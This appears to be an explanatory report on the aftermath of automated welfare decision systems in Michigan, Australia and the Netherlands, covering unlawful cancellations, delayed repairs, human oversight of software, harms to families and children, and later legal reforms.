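| MiDAS | Automatic fraud decisions (2015) | Wage reports, matching, case queues, letters, benefit payments |
| Robodebt | Averaging as proof of a debt (2019), open reviews (2022) | Tax data, reviews based on other evidence, debt collection |
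| Dutch childcare allowance | All-or-nothing repayment (2019), fraud register and risk model (2020) | Data from other agencies, automatic checks, debt collection |
| TCF | Cancellations (2024), other penalties (2025) | Demerits, warning letters, suspensions |

### Michigan: eleven more years of MiDAS

After August 2015, Michigan still used MiDAS to process claims, pay benefits and collect employers' contributions, but staff had to make the fraud findings. State law required an employee to examine the facts and decide independently that the violation was intentional, so approving a recommendation was not enough. This requirement is hard to enforce because a finding with an officer's name on it looks the same whether the officer studied the file or just accepted the system's flag.

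Replacing the software took much longer than halting the fraud decisions. In *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said the replacement would cost more than $78 million over a ten-year contract and promised a working system in 2025. Bridge Michigan reported that the state budget added $85 million in one-time funding for the replacement and other computer projects.

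By late 2025 the agency planned to open its new system, MiUI, to employers that December and to claimants the following summer, according to its *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025). Technical problems delayed the employer launch until 2026 (NFIB, *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026*, 2026). In October the state also sued the Trump administration for terminating federal funding for the unemployment system (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel Sues Trump Administration for Terminating Funding for Unemployment Insurance System*, 2026).

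For the final switch, the agency closed its website, phone lines and offices for a week so that staff could move claimants' records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). People who had not certified their job searches before the shutdown could do so afterwards but risked a late payment. MiUI opened fully on 9 November 2026, more than 11 years after auto-adjudication ended.

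The $78 million contract is nearly twice the combined total of Michigan's refunds and class action settlement. Not all of it is a cost of reversing MiDAS, since the state would have had to replace ageing software eventually. But for those 11 years, Michigan depended on the old platform while trying to prevent one of its original uses.

Michigan still supports automation. In *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026), officials describe automating routine work so that staff can give more attention to complex claims. Deciding which cases are routine is difficult, and MiDAS got this wrong when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as a routine case of fraud.

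### Robodebt: more data, less averaging

Australia still compares tax records with the income that benefit recipients declare. A discrepancy can prompt an inquiry, but Services Australia now needs payslips, bank statements or similar evidence to raise a debt.

The government has since made the data feed more detailed. Employers now report pay to the tax office each time they pay staff, and Services Australia uses these reports to fill in part of a recipient's income statement. Since December 2020, the law has counted wages when the employer pays them rather than when the person earns them, so staff no longer need to work out which days a payslip covers.

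For the woman in the first Robodebt example, the new records would show 13 payments of A$2,000 and then nothing, so nobody would have a reason to average her income. Sharing more data can therefore prevent Robodebt's error. But an employer's mistake can now appear in a recipient's statement before she has reported anything, and she has to notice it.

### How a new law failed to reach the software

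Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) began in July 2018. Outside firms, known as providers, help jobseekers find work and record a demerit when someone misses a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the jobseeker can meet the requirements. If it finds she can, she enters the "penalty zone". Her first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and her second costs two weeks'. A third ends her payment, and she must reapply and wait four weeks.

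Until April 2022, the law required an official to impose the penalty if the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that when an officer recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse, the system immediately cancelled the person's payment. Officers had not considered whether to cancel it, and the software gave them no opportunity to do so. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

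The mistake began with assumptions in the employment department, which was responsible for the policy. Its policy staff believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice, and assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording, and later said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

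Services Australia, whose officers handled the penalties, nearly caught the problem. In April 2021 it asked what removing "must" would change and called a meeting about the bill "critically important", but after the meeting it accepted the department's assurance that its processes could stay the same. Later quality checks missed the error because both agencies still believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

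Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the department may not have known enough to stop in September, but concluded that the March draft should have prompted it to stop. By waiting, the department had left jobseekers to bear the risk that it was acting unlawfully.

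The software also had faults unrelated to the new law. Two of them kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected 1,165 jobseekers. The department's repair then caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In a June 2025 review, Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound.

### A pause that other parts of the system ignored

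The department kept the Targeted Compliance Framework running and held back cancellations manually, which was unreliable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that another 45 jobseekers lost payments automatically, under a separate provision, after the department's secretary had decided to pause cancellations. It also describes a February 2025 letter warning a jobseeker that her next failure could end her payment, although the department had paused that penalty seven months earlier.

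ACOSS, a national welfare organisation, said in August 2025 that hundreds of thousands of people were also still having payments suspended each quarter. When a provider recorded a failure by someone in the penalty zone, the payment was suspended immediately, before Services Australia had investigated. Officers investigated 18,170 such failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 per cent after speaking to the jobseeker. So in about 4,900 cases, a jobseeker probably lost access to income, at least briefly, over a failure that an officer later rejected.

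The department reviewed the 985 cancellations individually. It aimed to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had properly considered their circumstances. By 1 December 2025 it had paid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. People it turned down could send more information, in some cases about events more than three years earlier.

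The Ombudsman judged this process unfair because it made jobseekers gather evidence to fix the government's mistake. The department took this approach because its compensation scheme requires a loss, and some people might have lost their payments under a lawful process too. But paying the other 360 people the same average amount would have cost only about A$520,000. After Robodebt, the government had refunded debts based on averaged income without asking whether each person might have owed the money anyway.

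A second fault may have affected far more people. Jobseekers whose payments were on hold had four weeks to get back in touch and meet their requirements, or the system would cancel the payments. From December 2020, the software started the four weeks on the wrong date, which effectively gave jobseekers two days less. The department discovered this in September 2024 and paused these cancellations as well.

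Economic Justice Australia, which represents welfare lawyers, estimates that the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The number who lost money because of the error is probably lower, because someone who had found a job and did not intend to get back in touch would have missed the correct deadline too. The department began inviting likely victims to claim compensation in October 2026, but an invitation does not guarantee payment, according to its *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*.

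On 26 October 2026 the department resumed these cancellations, along with suspensions for refusing suitable work. It first cleared everyone's recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says the software now counts from the right date, and that before suspending a payment, providers must declare that they are satisfied the jobseeker refused work. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that the system can still cancel payments without human oversight.

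Cancellations for repeated failures, which by law require the extra judgement, remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expects them to resume in early 2027 and repeats a government commitment to human involvement in key parts of the process. If they resume then, the department will have taken at least two and a half years from the pause to give officials a choice that Parliament created in 2022.

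### The Netherlands: old debts and new checks

The Dutch tax office also kept a fraud register, FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or "fraud signalling facility"), in which staff recorded tips and suspicions about some 270,000 people. Many did not know they were in it. The tax office shut the register down in February 2020, a few months before it switched off the risk model, and the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over it in 2022. Officials consulted FSV when making decisions, though the register made none itself. Shutting it down prevented further searches but did not correct decisions that earlier searches had influenced.

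Checking and collection continued in other forms. A letter of 6 July 2026 from the Ministerie van Financiën describes how the allowances agency, Dienst Toeslagen, now checks whether parents claiming childcare allowance are in work, education or another approved activity. The agency compares applications with income and education records automatically as far as it can. When the records are inconclusive, it selects some of the applications for officials to check by hand. The ministry says that having a partner abroad plays no role in itself, but it does not list all the selection criteria.

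The agency also uses data from childcare providers to correct payments during the year. If a parent appears to be claiming for too many hours, it writes to her and lowers her monthly advance unless she objects within three weeks. It expected to send between 5,500 and 9,000 of these letters in 2026. As under Robodebt, the agency's figure applies if a parent misses the letter. But she can correct it later, and the lower advance is meant to spare her a large debt at the end of the year. In a group of just over 100 people from the 2024 trial, the corrected figures matched the final ones.

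A bad data feed can still cause errors on a large scale. In early 2026, about 20 landlords supplied incorrect data, and the agency wrongly removed service charges from the rent allowance calculations of about 44,000 people. Each received a letter saying they had been overpaid. No safeguard caught the error before the decision, but the agency corrected it before collecting any money, which spared them an average repayment of €200, or almost €9 million in total.

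The tax office still collects debts owed to the agency. The government had paused collection for about 100,000 people connected with applications to the UHT, and by July 2026 it had lifted the pause for about 71,000 of them. It is now pursuing debts that the recovery did not cancel, such as those incurred since 2021. A parent who received compensation for a wrongful demand can therefore receive a new demand, possibly a correct one, from the same tax office.

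Several planned improvements to how the tax office treats debtors must wait until it has modernised its old collection systems. Adding people has not removed the risk of error. Staff following a faulty work instruction mishandled 595 payment plans, and people who had arranged to pay in instalments received reminders and enforcement notices. The agency reversed about €35,000 in wrongful charges.

### The case for leaving the platform in place

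Dienst Toeslagen pays about €22 billion a year to more than six million households. Turning off its software to remove an unlawful rule would have stopped payments to people the rule never affected. Even Michigan's planned replacement required a week without service after four years of preparation. Keeping the platform also saves money and preserves the records a government needs to find past mistakes.

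Critics can point to the Targeted Compliance Framework, where keeping the platform allowed automatic decisions to continue for two years after the law changed. Some cancellations went through even after the department decided to stop them. Keeping a platform that can still carry out forbidden decisions also makes it easy to resume them. Welfare organisations wanted the government to stop the whole framework, including suspensions.

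The practical argument for keeping a platform that pays benefits is very strong. But a government can keep the payments running and still remove the code that carries out the unlawful decision, along with the letters and deductions that depend on it. The argument therefore does not justify leaving the disputed function in place and relying on staff to block it. The TCF's faulty repairs show that removing the code requires careful testing.

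### How much does a human approver add?

Suppose software flags 1,000 claims and 400 of the flags are wrong. An officer who sees only the mismatch behind each flag cannot tell which ones. If she rejects 100 at random, about 360 of the remaining 900 will be wrong, which is still 40 per cent. If she contacts the claimants and finds and rejects half of the wrong flags, 200 of the remaining 800 will be wrong, or 25 per cent. Her review lowers the error rate only if she has information that the software lacked and the authority to act on it.

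Automation bias is excessive trust in a computer's advice, and the evidence for it among officials is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people can defer too much to both. Participants in a survey experiment also don't face the workload and targets of a benefits office.

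In practice, officials have sometimes changed very few automated decisions. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred results, for reasons that included lack of time and fear of their supervisors. Staff may also have usually agreed with the software, so the low rate alone does not show how often they deferred to it.

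*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found more independent judgement among staff who used a risk score to help screen calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, and the screeners were more likely to override a wrong score than a correct one. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

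Under the TCF, officers who spoke to jobseekers about their excuses rejected more than a quarter of the providers' findings, often because of an illness or a misunderstanding about the appointment. But the same officers did nothing to prevent the 985 unlawful cancellations, because neither their instructions nor the software required them to consider whether a cancellation was appropriate. Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that governments should have to show that such oversight works before they rely on it. A benefits agency could test this by giving officers some cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

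## Which harms could not be undone?

When a government cancels an unlawful debt, the law treats the debt as if it had never existed. But the person who paid it still went without the money for years, and may have sold a car, moved house or separated from a partner in the meantime. From easiest to hardest to repair, the losses are money, credit and housing, work and education, health, the years a child spends away from their parents, and death, which cannot be repaired at all.

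### Money, credit and homes

A refund with interest nearly restores what someone lost if it arrives before they have to borrow or sell. Suppose a Dutch family lost a €200,000 home in 2014 because the tax office demanded €20,000. Dutch house prices have roughly doubled since then, so the family has missed a gain of about €200,000, ten times the original demand.

In Michigan, the most useful figures on bankruptcy and eviction come from the class action settlement, but they are limited. A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Michigan (2024) that people who had suffered a "traumatic life event" because of a false accusation would receive substantial extra compensation. The settlement's 969 hardship awards appear to be this compensation. If nobody received more than one, about three in ten of the 3,206 claimants had suffered such an event.

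That share can't be applied to everyone MiDAS accused. People who had lost a home had more reason to claim, although some may have moved and never seen the notice. The settlement also excluded people whose money the state first took before March 2015. The figures do not separate bankruptcies from evictions or count lost jobs, and no trial tested whether a fraud finding caused each hardship.

A bankruptcy can stay on an American's credit report for up to ten years. If a MiDAS claimant went bankrupt in early 2014, the bankruptcy could have stayed on her report until about January 2024, when the judge approved the settlement. The settlement money could not get her the loans or apartments she had been refused in those years.

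The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in March 2026 that 242 parents had used an emergency procedure to prevent an eviction or a seizure of their property. The government had also helped settle 18 bankruptcies. These figures cover help given during the recovery and exclude the homes and businesses that parents had lost before it began.

### Work, education and health

Nobody knows how many children of Dutch victims fell behind at school or dropped out. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the UHT and the student grants agency had no legal basis for exchanging the data, and that the data would not show why a student had dropped out. When members asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number.

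The fullest account of the harm to children is *Erfenis van onrecht* ("legacy of injustice", 2025) by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a government-appointed committee under Mariëtte Hamer. The committee found that many of the children it studied, whom the authorities had placed in care, had not finished their education and had long-lasting, sometimes permanent, mental health problems. A young adult can return to college at 25, but she will start her career years late and may still have the health problems that interrupted her schooling.

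Proving that the Dutch childcare benefits affair caused an illness can take years. Hart van Nederland reported that Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, who had to repay tens of thousands of euros, won a ruling against the state, and that three years later an examination linked their family's psychiatric complaints to the affair.

Australia's royal commission concluded that Robodebt had "traumatised" people "on the off-chance they might owe money". It recommended that Services Australia avoid language that adds to the shame of receiving benefits, and that markers warning staff about a vulnerable recipient no longer expire automatically, since a person can still be ill when the marker runs out.

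### How many Dutch children went into care?

The published counts of children in care have grown partly because the UHT kept recognising more parents as victims. The minister for legal protection reported updated figures from Statistics Netherlands (CBS) in a letter (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2022). A later letter gave the result of matching victims' details with records of requests to place children in care (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2024). The highest figure comes from *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), by the current affairs programme EenVandaag, which gives no source for it.

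| Count | Children | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS, October 2021 | 1,115 | Placed in 2015–2020; 420 still in care at the end |
| CBS, May 2022 | 1,675 | Placed in 2015–2021; 555 still in care at the end |
| Matched records, September 2023 | 3,104 | Subject of a request for placement |
| EenVandaag, September 2026 | over 3,500 | Placed by a court since 2005 |

The number of children who returned to their parents is even less certain. EenVandaag cites an estimate of 5 per cent, again without a source. The minister's 2024 letter covers only families who had asked a special support team for help. Of their children, 858 had been in care at some point and 463 still were. The team recorded 36 returns to parents among its results.

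That leaves hundreds of children who had left care in some other way. Some may have gone home before the team got involved, while others turned 18. Two-thirds of the children in the second CBS count were no longer in care by the end of 2021. The 5 per cent estimate may therefore be about right for returns that followed the scandal, but it is probably too low for all the children who went home.

### Did the benefits affair cause the placements?

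The Dutch justice inspectorate reported that affected families were on average four times as likely as others to have a child under court-ordered supervision or guardianship (Inspectie JenV, 2023). The affair may have pushed families into crisis, or families already in difficulty may have been more likely to be affected by it.

CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) tried to separate these explanations. It studied just under 5,000 parents whom the tax office first wronged between 2012 and 2018. It could not include most other recognised victims, because the UHT had not established when the harm began for parents whose integral assessment was unfinished.

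CBS first compared these parents with other households that had received childcare allowance in the same period. The affected families were more often single-parent families, had lower incomes, and had already had more child protection measures before the tax office wronged them. CBS then used matching to select a smaller group of unaffected families with similar characteristics. If the affair had caused many child protection measures, the affected families should have had more of them than the matched families in the following years. CBS found no significant difference between the two groups, and no significant increase among the affected families after the harm began.

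This is good evidence against a large average effect, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. Suppose 200 of 5,000 matched families had a child under supervision or guardianship, compared with 220 affected families, including 20 that would not have without the affair. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the comparison might not reveal the 20 cases the affair caused.

The study could not distinguish a parent who had to repay €1,500 from one who had to repay €50,000. It followed families for only three years after the first wrongful correction in the tax office's records. If a family had that correction in 2014, lost its home in 2018 and had its children placed by a court in 2019, the study would miss the placement. It also analysed supervision and guardianship together, because the data did not allow a separate analysis of children who had left home.

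If the *NRC* report that Hart van Nederland covered is right, some parents were wrongly recognised as victims, and some of them may have been in the CBS group. Including families the affair had not harmed would make its average effect look smaller.

CBS at first stated in a summary heading that the affair did not increase the chance of child protection measures, which was more than its evidence supported. In January 2023 it changed the heading to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average, and Inspectie JenV adopted the new wording.

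Hamer's committee interviewed families and concluded that, for almost all of them, the affair had damaged family life so badly that a child eventually went into care. Debts led to stress, job losses and conflicts between partners, including in families that had previously lived quietly or kept their problems under control. Youth care workers often failed to analyse the causes of a family's difficulties, so they did not deal with the debts. Many parents did not understand what was happening to them either.

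The committee's interviews can't establish how many placements the affair caused nationally, because the committee had no comparison group and families who saw a connection with the affair had more reason to talk to it. But the interviews are compatible with the CBS result, since the affair could have been decisive for hundreds of children without producing a clear difference between the averages.

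### How delay made one separation permanent

The benefits affair put Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck in serious financial trouble. According to EenVandaag, the authorities placed their two very young daughters with a foster family. The younger was three months old, so the placement must have been in about October 2014, judging by her age and the length of her stay. It was supposed to be temporary, to give the parents time to get their affairs in order.

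She was five when the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing repayment rule in October 2019. Her parents regained custody only after the scandal came to light and they had gone through many legal proceedings. The girls went home later still, the elder in 2025, after 10 years and 9 months away, and the younger in the summer of 2026, after 11 years and 9 months.

In the first few months, solving the family's money problems might have been enough to bring the girls home. Ten years later, the foster home was the only one the younger girl could remember. She had rarely seen her parents, and when she did, it was often at an office where the four of them went to play. Sending her back at once would have separated her from the people who had raised her.

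The delay therefore added to the time the family had lost and allowed the child to form new attachments, which made a quick return harmful in itself. The daughters are home, but their father said the family could never recover those years. The family has since left the Netherlands.

Many affected families want someone to review each placement again and establish why it happened. They hoped a state commission, also led by Hamer, would do this, but for now it will give only a general judgement. Claudia van Bruggen, the junior justice minister, said in September 2026 that she had not made a final decision about individual reviews. A review of the files might show why a court placed a particular child, which a national average cannot show.

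### The Hague ruling on a victim's children

On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published its ruling that the state was liable for harm to three children of an affected mother. The tax office had reclaimed childcare allowance from her for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017. According to *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026), the office had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 in total, and the mother had lost her home twice. She later got almost €200,000 back but had to spend all of it on her debts.

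The state accepted that it was liable to the mother but not to her children, who had already received €6,000 or €8,000 each under the children's scheme. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the judges agreed with the state on one point, that the childcare allowance rules protect the parent who applies. Breaking those rules therefore does not automatically make the state liable to her children.

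The court found instead that the state had breached a separate, unwritten duty of care towards the children. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to consider children's interests when making decisions that affect them. These children depended on the family's income, and the tax office had made repeated demands over many years and deducted repayments from the mother's other benefits, so the state could have foreseen that the family would fall into severe financial need. The court held that the state had given too little weight to the children's interests.

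The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and that the state was not automatically liable to every victim's child. A family that had to repay €2,000 once would find it much harder to show that serious harm to the children was foreseeable.

The court held the state responsible but has not yet decided how much of the harm came from the benefits affair or how much the state must pay. It lacked the information to determine what harm the children had suffered, and van Arendonk reports signs that other problems in the family had also affected them. The judges planned a hearing on how to proceed and strongly advised the two sides to try to settle.

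### Deaths after Robodebt letters

The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives. Rhys Cauzzo died in January 2017, aged 28, while debt collectors were pursuing him for money Centrelink said he owed. Jarrad Madgwick died in May 2019, aged 22, soon after learning of a debt of about A$2,000. The commission said it was confident that these were not the only such deaths. It did not calculate a total and could not have done so from the evidence.

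A much larger number has also circulated. The department told the Senate that 2,030 people had died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a first letter under the programme. This count includes deaths from every cause. If a million people received letters and the department could observe each of them for an average of one year afterwards, an annual death rate of 2 in 1,000 would produce about 2,000 deaths even without Robodebt. The figure therefore can't show whether the scheme caused any deaths.

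Investigating individual deaths reveals more, but people who take their own lives were often under several pressures. If a man was depressed, out of work and behind on his rent when a debt notice arrived, no investigator can know for certain whether he would have lived without it. Australia's second class action settlement requires only that Robodebt materially contributed to the death, so an existing illness does not by itself rule out a family's claim.

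Both men died after late 2014, when government lawyers first doubted that the scheme's method was lawful, and before the refunds of 2020.

### People who stay away from the government

Affected Dutch parents and children told Hamer's committee, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, that they feared the government and its agencies, which they felt could take their lives away from them. According to the committee, what the parents and children later learned about the affair and the recovery had only increased this fear. One parent said her children did not dare ask for help in case they had to deal with youth care again. Another said the family would never accept help from those agencies.

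People who avoid the government can lose money they are entitled to. A mother who could claim €400 a month but doesn't for five years would lose €24,000, close to the minimum compensation of €30,000. Fear can also keep parents from seeking compensation, because they have to apply for recognition and then apply again for additional damage. The government tried to lower this barrier by letting people who had been through the affair help parents use MijnHerstel.

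The interviews show that some people have this fear, but not how many go without benefits because of it. Application records don't include people who never apply, and a victim may have stopped claiming because her income rose or her children no longer needed childcare. Researchers could compare victims with similar families, as CBS did for child protection, and check whether victims who still qualified for a benefit were less likely to claim it.

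### Do recognition and practical help repair more than money?

One young person told Hamer's committee that a million euros would not solve the problem. Another wanted to lose the label of "unmanageable child". Many of the children had not known why their parents were in debt or why they had to leave home, and some had blamed themselves. An official finding that the state caused a family's troubles can correct that belief in a way that money cannot. The committee therefore wanted the government to recognise children who had been in care as victims in their own right.

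The satisfaction data give this view some support. In a September 2023 survey, more than 80 per cent of parents were satisfied with the team that supports families affected by a placement, according to the Minister voor Rechtsbescherming. Parents may also value renewed contact with their children even if they can't recover the years they lost. By the spring of 2024 the team had recorded 52 cases of such contact, more than the 36 returns.

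Parents were also fairly positive about the integral assessment. The government told the Tweede Kamer that 71 per cent gave it at least 7 out of 10. But of the parents who had objected to a decision, only 47 per cent felt the final decision did justice to their situation, and 29 per cent felt it did not.

None of these surveys compared recognition with money, and many of the parents who rated the assessment had also received at least €30,000. Parents may have liked a helpful case handler without recovering their health or their relationship with their children. Parents who distrusted the government most were probably less likely to ask for its help or answer its questions.

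The committee asked for generous financial support as well as recognition. The mother in the Hague case received recognition and almost €200,000, all of which went to pay her debts. She needed the money because an apology would have left those debts unpaid, but it did not give her children back the years of security they had lost.

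## Did automated deciding come back?

None of the three governments is known to have resumed the practice it stopped. Australia no longer treats averaged income as proof of a debt, Michigan requires an employee to make each fraud finding, and the Netherlands has not brought back the all-or-nothing rule or the old risk model. But Australia has introduced new automation in aged care and disability support, some of which involves more judgement than calculating a Robodebt did.

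### Which Australian reforms became law?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation, with a clear way for people to seek review of decisions, plain-language notices and business rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

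| What the commission proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One legal framework for government automation | Still in consultation in September |
| Public notice that an agency uses automation | A duty under privacy law from 10 December |
| Business rules and algorithms open to outside experts | No general duty |
| A body to audit automated decisions | Not created |
| Publication of important first-level tribunal decisions | Law since October 2024 |
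| A revived Administrative Review Council, which advises on how agencies make decisions | Law since October 2024 |

The tribunal's replacement must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, which should make a ruling like the one against averaging in March 2017 harder to overlook. The government also proposed requiring public servants to help the Ombudsman, whom officials had misled about Robodebt. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes an offence of withholding reasonable assistance.

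Progress on the general framework has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) says public consultation closed in January 2025. But in September 2026 the attorney-general's spokesperson said consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had just introduced her own bill, which the government was unlikely to support. The bill would create a public register of automated systems and let people override their results. It would also require human oversight of high-risk decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

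Until a framework exists, Parliament authorises automation one law at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. That requirement would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because social security law already allowed computers to make decisions and the unlawful part of the scheme was income averaging.

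Disclosure has also been poor. The information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. None published a policy on how it used the technology. The new privacy duty should improve disclosure, but people will not be able to learn from an agency's privacy policy which rule produced their debt.

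### New automation in aged care and disability support

Since November 2025, an automated tool has set the level of funding for older people who need care at home, using information collected by human assessors. iTnews reports that assessors could not override the result, even when someone's health had got worse and the tool placed them in a lower category. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. That number doesn't measure the error rate, since people may challenge correct decisions or accept wrong ones.

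The assessors were in a weaker position than Michigan's fraud examiners, who could in principle have rejected a finding. After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed some results to be corrected. Chaney says the change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", so an assessor who thinks a borderline result is probably wrong may still have to accept it.

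Australia's parliament passed changes that could give software a larger role in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The changes became law on 20 August 2026, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026). The government described the automation as help with administrative tasks such as processing payments. But the bill's explanatory memorandum, which iTnews quotes, also covers decisions that involve discretion or an "evaluative judgement".

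The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that a calculator is better than a person at a long sum because the sum has one right answer. Deciding how much help someone with a fluctuating illness needs is different because it means weighing several considerations, and two careful officials could reasonably disagree. Software can apply the same weights to everyone, but this may make it consistently wrong about people whose circumstances its designers did not expect.

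The law contains safeguards that Robodebt lacked. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the changes in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days leaves little time to test a system or get a court to stop it.

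The protections against wrongful debts are stronger. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) says the agency must tell a participant why it believes she owes a debt and give her 28 days to respond. It must then explain any decision to recover the money. She can offer other evidence if she has not kept records in the required form, and the agency can waive debts under A$500 that would cost too much to collect. These rules would have helped many people with Robodebts, but a participant who never receives the notice could still miss her chance to respond.

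### What happened to the officials?

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson and Brown report in *'Grossly disappointing'* that Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services while the 2015 cabinet submission was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison and three other senior officials, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corruption.

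The commission did not refer either finding to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not have used key admissions in a criminal trial, because witnesses at the commission's hearings must answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, and in return the law limits how prosecutors can use what they say. This rule helped the commission establish what the officials had done but made it harder to prosecute them.

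The same week, the government released the chapter of the royal commission's report that had been sealed since 2023. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the commissioner had recommended investigations by the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal professional body, department heads and the public service commission. All of those investigations had finished before the release. The public service commission announced in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but it could not fine or demote people who had already left.

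In 2017, Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's account although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of charges "grossly disappointing". The findings give officials a reason not to mislead colleagues or the Ombudsman, but less reason to ask whether a scheme is lawful. Officials' failure to ask that question kept Robodebt going for years.

### Were the tax office's letters another Robodebt?

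In September 2026, accountants began complaining about letters from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to small employers. Employers must pay a percentage of wages into their workers' retirement accounts, known as superannuation. If they pay late or too little, they owe a charge that includes interest. The ATO compares payroll reports with records from the retirement funds and writes to employers who appear to have missed a payment.

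Critics called this a new Robodebt. *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* (Tse, 2026) describes more than 30 letters that warned of a possible audit unless the employer paid or proved the data wrong. Like Robodebt, the letters put the burden of proof on the recipient, but the calculation is different.

| | Robodebt | Superannuation letters |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A year's income spread over fortnights | Payroll reports matched with fund records |
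| If the recipient did nothing | A debt, usually based on averaging | A risk of audit |
| Who needed to find records | Benefit recipients, often from former employers | Employers, who should have their own payroll records |

Suppose an employer owed A$3,000 in superannuation by 28 October and paid it on 10 November. The worker has been paid in full, but the employer still owes a late-payment charge. If the money arrived on 27 October and the fund assigned it to the wrong quarter, the employer owes nothing and the letter is wrong. This method produces errors when a record is inaccurate or the ATO matches it incorrectly, whereas averaging could produce a false debt even when every record was accurate.

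In one case reported in the press, a Melbourne restaurant owner said through his tax adviser that he had paid his workers' superannuation a little late because of cash flow problems (Santhebennur, 2026, *The ATO 'doesn't want to budge'*). He may have good reason to ask for leniency, but his account does not show that the data were wrong. The 30 letters can't establish an error rate either, because the critics did not select them at random.

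*ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that the ATO told Parliament it had used forms of AI for decades but that its data matching was separate. This does not answer the complaint, because Robodebt applied a simple rule to unsuitable data and did not need AI.

On 17 November Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed that the ATO had paused the letters while it improved its processes (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*). The pause came about two months after the first complaints. Robodebt continued for almost three years after it came under heavy public criticism, apart from a partial suspension in 2017. Employers have more influence than benefit recipients, which may explain some of the difference, but officials had also seen what happened when a department defended doubtful debts.

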